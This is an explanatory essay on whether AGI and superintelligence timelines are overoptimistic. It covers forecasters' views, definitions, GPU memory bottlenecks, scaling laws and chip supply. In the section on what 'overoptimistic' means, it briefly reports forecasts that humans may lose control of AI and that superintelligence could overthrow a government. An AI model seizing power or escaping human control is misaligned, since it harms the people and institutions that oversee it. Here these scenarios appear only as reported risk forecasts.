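# Are AGI and superintelligence timelines overoptimistic, and what does the AI bubble debate say about them?

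## What do AGI, superintelligence and "timeline" mean, and who expects what?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. By these definitions, neither exists in December 2026. A timeline is a forecast of when one of them will arrive. Many AI researchers and company leaders have short timelines, meaning they expect AI to match or pass human experts within a few years. Skeptics think this is unlikely because of limits on chips and energy, diminishing returns, or slow adoption by firms. Some also say current AI investment is a bubble.

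A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by running data through the model, and inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both use computing power, or "compute", which researchers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, a company's existing chips do the work of three times as many. Researchers therefore also speak of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate its growth from three trends. Compute per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year,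 and they warn that every input is uncertain. Skeptics who say chips have stopped improving are disputing the first trend, and those who say investors will run out of patience are disputing the second. AI that does AI research would mostly speed up the third.

A bubble is investment, or a level of asset prices, well above what later earnings justify. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center and earns back $6 billion over its life, the investors lose money even if every chip runs at full load and the customers are satisfied. Conversely, AI that falls well short of AGI might still earn enough to pay for the data centers. Whether AGI is near and whether the investment will pay off are therefore separate questions, though an answer to one may be some evidence about the other.

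### How the definition moves the date

An AI system could plausibly prove theorems beyond the reach of any living mathematician and do most desk work passably, yet be unable to edit a video to a professional standard or fold laundry. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, points out that AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI is behind on laundry, but Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects it to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027, according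 to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

Whether the imaginary system counts as AGI depends on the definition. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. The system may well meet it, because "most" leaves room for a failure at video editing and folding laundry isn't a cognitive task. If AGI means doing any cognitive task at a skilled human's level, the system doesn't qualify until someone fixes the video editing. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher who works on making large models run on cheap hardware, objects in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that the usual definitions leave out physical work, which Dettmers describes as the largest part of the economy. By that standard, the system would also have to fold laundry. People using these three definitions could agree about everything the system can and cannot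 do and still date AGI years apart.

The same problem arises within mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of inquiry, however many proofs it finds. People who think a mathematician's job is to prove theorems will say AI can already do it, while those who think the job is to decide which theorems are worth having will disagree.

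Definitions of "superintelligence" vary even more. Patel uses the word for AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Genewein and colleagues reserve it for a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. They place a system that only equals human experts in every field between AGI and superintelligence. Patel could therefore be right about 2030 even if superintelligence, by the Google DeepMind definition, were still some way off.

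Some forecasters deal with this by replacing the broad terms with milestones that a company could recognize from the inside. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company has reached roughly when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human research team in the world with no AI. Neither milestone is AGI, and headlines that give the group's date for "AGI" usually report the date of something narrower.

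A timeline is most useful as a set of probabilities by date rather than a single year, for example 20% by 2029 and 50% by 2040. People tend to quote the median, which is the date at which the probability reaches 50%. Two forecasters can share a median of 2040 while one rules out 2028 and the other gives it a one-in-six chance. That difference matters more than the median to anyone who has to prepare for early arrival.

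### Three claims that usually travel together

Williams calls a set of views common among people who work on AI and AI safety the "superintelligence perspective", and divides it into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, which will then speed up AI progress dramatically, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that this process will quickly produce superintelligence. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to do so.

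A person can accept one of these claims and doubt another. They might think AI will probably do most AI research soon, but doubt that the world will change fast, because hospitals, courts and power grids are slow to adapt. Doubts about each step also compound. In an invented example, someone might give a 70% chance to the automation of AI research, 50% to superintelligence following quickly if that happens, and 40% to rapid transformation if both happen. Multiplied, these give a 14% chance of all three, though no single estimate is below 40%.

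Skeptics doubt different steps on the path to superintelligence. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering that large AI experiments need, and that research will go faster as a result. But Lambert doesn't think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature", and so doesn't expect automated engineering to lead to superintelligence. Dettmers, who has written that AGI will never happen, reports in *dlab Open Source Week* (2026) that AI agents have cut research projects from a year of work to weeks, sometimes days. These two views are compatible, so we can't infer much about what someone thinks AI can do from the label "AI skeptic".

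Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt the last claim most. They call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, although readers often take the word to mean unimportant.

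Someone can also doubt the two claims about AI research and superintelligence and still expect a good deal of change. Genewein and colleagues consider a case where the best models hardly improve but the cost of running them keeps falling, by what they conservatively estimate is a factor of four each year. A job that needs $1 billion of compute today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could afford cognitive work that only a few laboratories can afford now.

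Williams, who leans toward the skeptics, thinks their best arguments challenge only the speed and scale of the change believers expect, not its direction. On this view, self-improvement may be slower, superintelligence more uneven and the transformation more gradual. That seems right about Lambert and about Kapoor and colleagues, but it doesn't fit Dettmers well, because he calls superintelligence a fantasy.

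### What "overoptimistic" means here

An overoptimistic timeline puts too much probability on early dates. "Optimistic" here means expecting early arrival, whether or not that would be good, and some of the people with the shortest timelines are the most frightened. Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano are both optimists in this sense. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project and a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, told Patel that humans will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. He also sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

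A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake, such as giving a 2% chance to something that deserved 30%, and that mistake may be more harmful.

Most of these forecasts assume that AI development isn't slowed down, a condition people often leave out when they repeat them. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Christiano's one-in-three estimate holds "absent any slowing down". If governments or companies decide to hold AI development back and superintelligence fails to appear in 2027, that would not show the forecasters were wrong about the technology. Christiano himself hopes the condition won't be met, because he wants developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms until safety work catches up. The condition makes short timelines harder to check afterwards, because both sides could still defend their views after a partial slowdown.

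### Who expects what in late 2026

The clearest recent statement of the disagreement is the conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil that Patel published on November 27, 2026. Patel asked how likely it is that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Patel's written summary gives Erdil's figure as around 20%, but in the conversation Erdil said "10-20%" over the next three years, a slightly longer window.

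Erdil traces the gap to one idea, the software-only singularity. In this scenario, the stock of chips stays fixed and the supply of real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI uses them more efficiently to do AI research. That research produces still better AI, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fizzles out. It might compress ten years of progress into six months. Erdil doesn't rule this out, but he thinks there isn't enough evidence to be highly confident in it. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not to come in 2027, and that today's weaknesses, such as the huge amounts of data AI needs to learn from, would then disappear relatively quickly.

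Patel expected a debate, but the two men agreed more than he had expected. They don't think the gap between their probabilities is huge, and simple arithmetic supports them. A probability of 20% is odds of one to four, and 50% is even odds. Erdil would move from 20% to 50% if he saw one piece of evidence that was four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. If he started at 10%, the evidence would have to be nine times as likely. Both men think that even the lower figure calls for a serious plan.

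Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The 20% is for a different milestone, so the two figures can't be placed on one probability curve. Judging by both, Erdil expects a fairly long wait but takes the possibility of a short one seriously.

| Who | What they expect | When, and how likely | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, absent any slowing down | November 2026, via Mowshowitz |
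| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | November 2026, in the debate with Patel |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly as early as 2027 | November 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert; later, full automation | About 20% before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation | November 2026, in the debate with Patel |
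| Nathan Lambert | Rapid progress, but not toward general superintelligence | Superhuman AI engineers in a few years | October 2026 |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Transformative AI, at a pace that people and institutions set | No date | November 2026 |
| Tim Dettmers | No AGI as people commonly conceive of it | Never | December 2025 |

Several of these forecasts changed recently. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and reports that this view changed in the three months before the November essay. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 between the start of the year and April. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029; by November 10, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Patel now has one of the shorter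 timelines in the table, but still thinks it naive to conclude that a current model can automate all white-collar work, because today's models lack basic abilities to learn, which holds back their productivity (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

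## Do the physical limits of chips rule out AGI?

Tim Dettmers thinks AGI will never arrive, and most of his argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* is about hardware. He thinks AGI forecasters treat computing as an abstraction and forget that it is a physical process, limited by distance and energy. He knows the subject well. By his account, Nvidia used his research on low-precision numbers in Blackwell, its previous generation of AI chips.

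### The argument from moving data

A computer has to fetch distant data before it can do arithmetic on it. Smaller transistors keep making the arithmetic more efficient, but they help much less with the fetching, which takes more resources as the distance grows (Dettmers says with the square of the distance). For example, he notes that the three levels of cache, the memory inside a processor, use the same technology, but the larger levels are slower because they sit further from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Designers have responded by giving memory more and more of the chip's area. Dettmers writes that a company could easily build a chip with an enormous number of arithmetic circuits, but most of them would be useless because the memory couldn't supply them with data.

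He then applies this to the history of GPUs, the chips that run most AI. In his view they "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and have since improved only through features that designers can add only once. Engineers moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, then 8-bit and 4-bit ones, halving the data per number each time. They also added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers together, and high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor. A 4-bit number has only sixteen possible values, so there isn't much left to cut. Dettmers expects any further change of number format to trade memory against speed instead of improving both. He thought the remaining gains would come from the rack, a cabinet in which dozens of GPUs work as one machine, and would run out in "maybe 2026, maybe 2027".

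Dettmers doubts that anyone will find a better kind of model that could make up for stalled progress in chips. Almost every large language model is a transformer, a design that alternates between gathering relevant information from across the text and processing that information at each position. He thinks any useful computation has to do these two jobs and that the transformer does them in the simplest way, so he concludes that it is "close to physically optimal".

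He thinks brains have hit a similar limit. The calories a primate can find limit how many neurons it can support, and cooking raised that limit for humans. But a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and her gut couldn't supply enough energy if brains were any bigger.

The forecast follows from these points and the claim that linear progress in AI needs exponentially more resources. While GPUs improved exponentially, their gains met that growing need. Once those gains stop, budgets have to grow exponentially instead, which they can't do for long. In December 2025, Dettmers estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

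### The memory bottleneck in numbers

The first part of this argument is right. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, as Srivastava, Modi and colleagues explain, the GPU has to load all the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from its memory. It also loads a cache of results it has already computed from the conversation so far.

Dataku lists the B200, a Blackwell GPU, at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and its memory bandwidth at 8 trillion bytes a second. At those rates, software must do about 560 operations on each byte it fetches from memory to keep all the arithmetic circuits busy.

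Now take an imaginary model with 100 billion weights of one byte each, answering a single user. Each weight takes part in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Reading the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.044 milliseconds, so the chip uses about 0.4% of its capacity. The obvious remedy is to answer many users together, because one reading of the weights then serves all of them. Leaving the caches out for the moment, the shares come out like this:

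| Users answered together | Operations per byte fetched | Share of the B200's arithmetic in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 20 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 200 | 36% |
| 281 | 562 | 100% |

The last rows don't hold once the caches are counted. Users can share the weights, but the chip has to store and read a separate cache for each conversation. The B200 has 192 GB of memory, and this model's weights take up 100 GB. If each conversation needs 1 GB, only 92 users fit. Reading everything then takes 24 milliseconds per token, and the chip uses about 17% of its arithmetic capacity. If the users are running AI agents with long histories, and each needs 5 GB, only 18 fit and the chip uses only about 3%.

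Nvidia has in effect tested this by selling two versions of one chip. The H200 is an H100 with larger, faster memory and the same arithmetic speed. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the H200 generates up to 1.9 times as much text per second as the H100 when running a 70-billion-weight model.

The imbalance has also been growing. By Dataku's figures, the H200 needs to do about 410 operations per byte read from memory to stay busy, and the newer B200 needs 560. An older hardware study, reposted by ALLPCB, reported that computing performance doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1. At those rates, the operations needed per byte grow almost fourfold in ten years. *RPU* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, leave more of the hardware idle and use more energy per answer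 than most models. It proposes a chip built around memory bandwidth to fix this.

### Dan Fu's reply

A week after Dettmers's essay, Dan Fu replied with a post called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, at Together AI, which sells AI computing and so has a commercial interest in the idea that today's hardware can deliver much more. Together AI's summary of the post, *Research POV* (2025), argues that leading training runs use only about 20% of the operations their chips could perform, and that inference often uses less than 10%. It also argues that the models people were judging in late 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so their performance was little guide to what much larger clusters of new GPUs would produce.

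Meta's own number supports the 20% figure. Nesov, commenting on Meta's announcement of its Llama 4 Behemoth model, quotes the company's number of 390 trillion operations per second per GPU. Meta used H100s and 8-bit numbers. Its number is 20% of the 1,979 trillion at which Dataku rates the H200, which has the same arithmetic circuits as the H100.

But it's less clear that the unused 80% can be recovered. In inference, low utilization is mostly due to the memory bottleneck. The hypothetical B200 above ran at 3% with no fault in its software, so the single-digit figures Fu cites partly reflect the same problem Dettmers describes. Better software can help more in training, which processes huge batches of text at once and reuses each weight many times.

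Both have had considerable room for improvement through software. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Nvidia got up to 1.6 times the performance on a standard set of industry tests from one round to the next through software changes alone. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes an automated optimizer that tripled the peak output of unmodified B200 chips compared with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models.

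Still, this headroom can be used only once. Going from 20% to an impossible 100% would multiply training compute by five. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a factor of five equals about eight months of growth. Fu's first point shows that Dettmers's limit was further away than it looked in 2025, but not that there is no limit.

### Did GPUs stop improving in 2018?

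Price data don't fit the claim. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks computing trends, finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, a dollar buys about 3.3 times as much performance after three years. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone who looked only at the flat period could have concluded that the improvement was over.

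Dettmers's claim is partly defensible because much of this improvement doesn't come from better silicon. The B200 does 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H200, but it consists of two large pieces of silicon joined together, so the gain per piece is about 14%. The B200 also draws 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H200. The phrase "no longer improve meaningfully" is a bit harsh but not absurd for 8-bit arithmetic on a single piece of silicon.

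Customers pay for answers, though, and the gains in answers per dollar are much bigger. In *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark that replays real coding sessions, the B300, a later Blackwell chip, gave 12 times the H100's performance per dollar on one large model. The B300 was using 4-bit numbers, the last item on Dettmers's list of one-off features. Memory made a difference too. The B300 has 50% more than the B200, and with 384 agent sessions running at once, 91% of the stored conversation data it needed was still in fast memory, compared with 73% for the B200 with 196 sessions.

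Racks have also kept improving. NVIDIA (2026) compared its newest system, Vera Rubin, with the last Blackwell rack, the GB300, on a very large model called Kimi K3. At a similar speed for each user, Vera Rubin produced about 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt. This fits the memory calculation, because each Rubin chip was answering 32 requests at a time (1,024 requests on 32 chips), compared with one for each Blackwell chip (48 requests on 48 chips). The advantage should be smaller where the older system is less short of memory, and HardverFokusz.hu reports that a 72-chip Rubin system was only 95% faster than the GB300 in the September round of the industry tests. The improvement for a buyer is probably between two and ten times, depending on the job.

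Competition can also improve performance per dollar without any advance in physics, because chip prices include the seller's profit and Nvidia now has competitors. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Amazon's chip delivers up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 rack, though the Nvidia system starts its answers sooner. Constantin's *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* (2026) reports that OpenAI has designed its own inference chip, which beat the GB300 on power efficiency and response speed.

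So GPU performance per cost did not max out in 2018. Dettmers is right that the gains come from a series of separate tricks and that each trick has a limit. But his own list has half a dozen of them, and larger racks, bigger memory stacks and specialized chips have since added more. Perhaps chips now improve through a run of one-off features. To show that the run is ending, one would need to show that no more tricks are coming. Dettmers mostly asserts this, except for number formats, where he has done the research and is probably right.

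### One or two more years of scaling

Dettmers called the scaling gains of 2025 unimpressive and wrote that 2026 and 2027 needed to be better. The first of those two years ends this month.

His reading of 2025 was doubtful even then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many tests into one index, and the best score on it rose almost twice as fast over the two years to late 2025 as over the previous two. Epoch links the change to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and its developers reward success. That counts against a plateau, but it isn't evidence that bigger training runs alone caused the speedup. Mathematicians, at least, don't seem to have run into a plateau in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and 6% credited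 AI with a substantial research contribution.

Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents also rose, by 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Total 8-bit computing power rose only 2.6-fold in that time. The difference comes largely from newer chips that suit the work better. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index used for the estimate, which counts memory and the links between chips as well as operations per second, so it includes the things Dettmers says matter. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives 1.8, meaning that each unit of raw computing power in the world's stock of chips could do almost 80% more agent work than a year earlier. If chip designers had already reached a hard limit on data movement, that ratio would be close to one.

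Epoch expects this pace to slow. Li's figure measures capacity for running finished models, whereas Dettmers was mainly predicting the end of gains from larger training runs. The 2.6-fold growth in plain computing power is a closer test of that prediction. It isn't a stall either, but it comes less from better design than from companies buying a lot of chips.

The second year runs to December 2027, and builders are still planning for growth beyond it. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Dettmers's claim that further scaling is "physically infeasible" looks wrong for the period he named. He could still be right about rack-level gains, since Rubin is only now arriving and nobody has measured what comes after it.

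### A limit on one chip and a limit on the total

Even if Dettmers is completely right about chips and performance per dollar never improves again, companies can still buy more of them. According to Epoch AI's shipment data, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their total computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 20% more powerful, and the rest of the growth came from shipping more chips. Memory bandwidth also adds up across chips, and the total bandwidth shipped has grown 4.1-fold a year, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*.

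Genewein and colleagues estimate growth in effective compute at 11.25-fold a year, which includes a 1.5-fold yearly gain in compute per dollar. If that gain stalled completely, growth would drop to 7.5-fold a year. Any given increase in effective compute would then take roughly 20% longer, so a level that was five years away would be about six years away.

This is too optimistic in one respect, because spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year, and progress would depend more on spending if chips stalled. The three factors also affect one another, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on better chips. But it's difficult to argue that a hardware stall would rule out AGI forever unless growth in spending and improvements in algorithms also stopped.

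Better algorithms currently seem to contribute more to AI progress than better chips. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. If the 49% annual gain in chip performance per dollar lowered that cost proportionally, the cost would still have fallen about 9-fold a year without it. These figures measure the cost of existing abilities, so they don't establish how fast new ones appear.

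It also makes the claim about the transformer harder to believe, at least if "close to physically optimal" means that little improvement is left in the models. Some of the change is in the architecture itself. Quilici and colleagues describe a Qwen model that replaces the usual attention mechanism in many of its layers with one whose memory needs stay constant as the conversation gets longer, whereas those of ordinary attention grow with every token. This directly addresses the cache problem that held the imaginary B200 to 3%. Dettmers had dismissed such designs as offering "very minimal gains", but PodRocket's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, which summarizes a 2026 conversation between him and Fu about their disagreement, includes designs beyond the classic transformer among the things to watch.

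### Engineering limits and laws of physics

Some limits on computing are laws of physics. Signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing a bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat (Landauer's principle). Today's chips are far from the second limit. A B200 drawing 1,000 watts uses roughly 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit operation. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, that energy would be about 70,000 times the minimum. Getting close to the minimum is an engineering problem that nobody knows how to solve, and perhaps nobody ever will.

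The memory bottleneck is also mostly an engineering problem. Data must always travel some distance, but designers choose how far and what to give up in exchange. The chip company Groq puts all the memory on the processor itself, and its chip moves 150 trillion bytes a second, compared with 8 trillion for the B200. But memory on the processor takes up far more room per byte, so each chip holds less and a large model needs a great many of them. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that different agent tasks need very different ratios of arithmetic to memory, which favors a mix of specialized chips over one general design. As Dettmers predicted, these designs involve trade-offs, but they are still improvements for the jobs they suit.

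I think Dettmers's example of the brain works against him if it is used to argue that AGI is physically impossible. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a fiftieth of what one B200 chip uses, so physics allows human intelligence on that much power. The limit he describes is on what a pregnant primate can digest, which doesn't apply to a data center. Commenting on a forum as tim_dettmers, he argued that the brain packs in computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer people will ever design, and that a silicon copy would overheat. He thought stacking memory in layers might help, but that the manufacturing was too unreliable to be worthwhile. He may be right about silicon, but that would mean machines need much more power and space than brains do, and data centers already have both.

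Dettmers describes the limits of hardware in detail but never estimates how much computing AGI would take, which is the largest gap in his argument. Those limits rule out AGI only if it needs more computing than they allow. Someone who thinks AGI needs a million times today's effective compute has reason to find his essay alarming. But if it needs a hundred times, the growth rates above would reach that in about two years if chips keep improving, and in a little over two if they never improve again.

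## Does progress need ever more resources, and can the supply keep up?

Estimating how much more compute AGI needs requires knowing how much extra compute improves a model. Dettmers argues that linear progress needs exponentially more resources. He has good evidence for this if progress means lower error in predicting text, which AI researchers have measured for years.

### The scaling law

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The model reads a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate the loss, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then average the results over many tokens, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at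 60% the loss would be 0.51. The loss can't fall to zero, because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

Researchers who train many models of different sizes find that the loss roughly follows a simple formula, called a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and E is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the reducible error, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows. Halving this error takes 2^(1/α) times the compute.

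In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that error falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Halving the error therefore takes 1/0.05 = 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. Each 11% cut in error takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Dettmers's claim fairly describes this formula.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers had been building models too large and giving them too little text. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and beat a model with 280 billion that had used the same compute. They also put the floor E into their formula, which the 2020 formula for compute had left out. If model and text grow together, their numbers imply an exponent of about 0.15, and halving the reducible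 error takes about 90 times the compute. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found problems with that fit and redid it, which brings the exponent to about 0.18 and the multiple to about 50. (This is the same Ege Erdil who debated Kokotajlo.)

Most of the drop from a million to fifty comes from halving a different quantity. Kaplan's exponent applies to the whole loss, while the later ones apply only to the part above the floor, which is small in a good model. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was about 1.97, of which only 0.16 was reducible. A hundred times more compute would cut the reducible part to 0.07, lowering the whole loss by less than 5%. The 2020 formula predicts a fall of 21% for the same increase. Later work therefore made better use of compute but, if anything, made the diminishing returns look worse.

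### What a small fall in error buys

Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long and one of them decides whether it works. An older model gives the right token a probability of 1%, and a newer model gives it 50%. If the two models are equally good on every other token, the newer one's average loss is only 0.004 lower, but it finds the decisive step half the time, while the older model almost never does. Most tokens are easy, such as the second half of a long word or a closing bracket. Models learned those long ago, so the remaining improvements tend to come on the hard ones.

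*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric average of the probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. This difference compounds over longer passages, so the newer model assigns a correct passage of 100 tokens about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

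Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected these numbers for a change in how its models split text into tokens. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the sample of code is small.

A lower loss doesn't always mean a more capable model either. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's combined index of tests, called AECI. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, gives both numbers for several models:

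| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The difference is due to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and doesn't show up in the loss. So the scaling law for pretraining describes only part of how models improve. But reinforcement learning also seems to have steep diminishing returns. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published a chart showing that mathematics scores rose roughly linearly as the compute for reinforcement learning grew exponentially.

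Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, the way each degree is the same amount of temperature. A test score may rise slowly while usefulness rises quickly, or the reverse. Loss is a well-defined quantity, so "linear progress needs exponential resources" is a meaningful claim about loss, but whether it holds for capability depends on the measure. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, but Lewis's objection applies to those too.

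Even if Dettmers is right about capability, progress would continue steadily for as long as resources kept growing exponentially. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between, depending on the returns.

### The economists' version

Economists have found this pattern in other fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. They found that growth per researcher falls nearly everywhere they looked. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

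Skeptics cite falling research productivity as a reason to expect a slowdown, and it is one if the number of researchers stops growing. But the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years for the whole period because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Someone in 1975 who foresaw the fall in chip researchers' productivity and concluded that chips would soon stop improving would have been wrong for decades. AI progress also depends a lot on how long its inputs can keep growing.

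### Chips

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At the slower rate, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years instead of 15 months. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its Rubin chips by July.

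Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the supply of AI computing power. Training can keep outgrowing the supply for a while if it takes a larger share of the world's chips. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world had AI chips equal to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its 16-bit peak, they could do 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations in a year. The largest training run known to Epoch, for the 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly 0.25% of that. If training grows fivefold a year and the supply 2.5-fold, this share doubles every year and would reach 100% after eight or nine years.

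A few companies can increase their share a good deal, though none could get near 100%, because customers and researchers need chips too. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (no relation to Dwarkesh Patel), says in an interview that OpenAI and Anthropic take about a third of the computing power that comes online this year, and that their share is rising (Patel, 2026). If it reached half by 2028, the amount they take would grow about 22% a year faster than the total.

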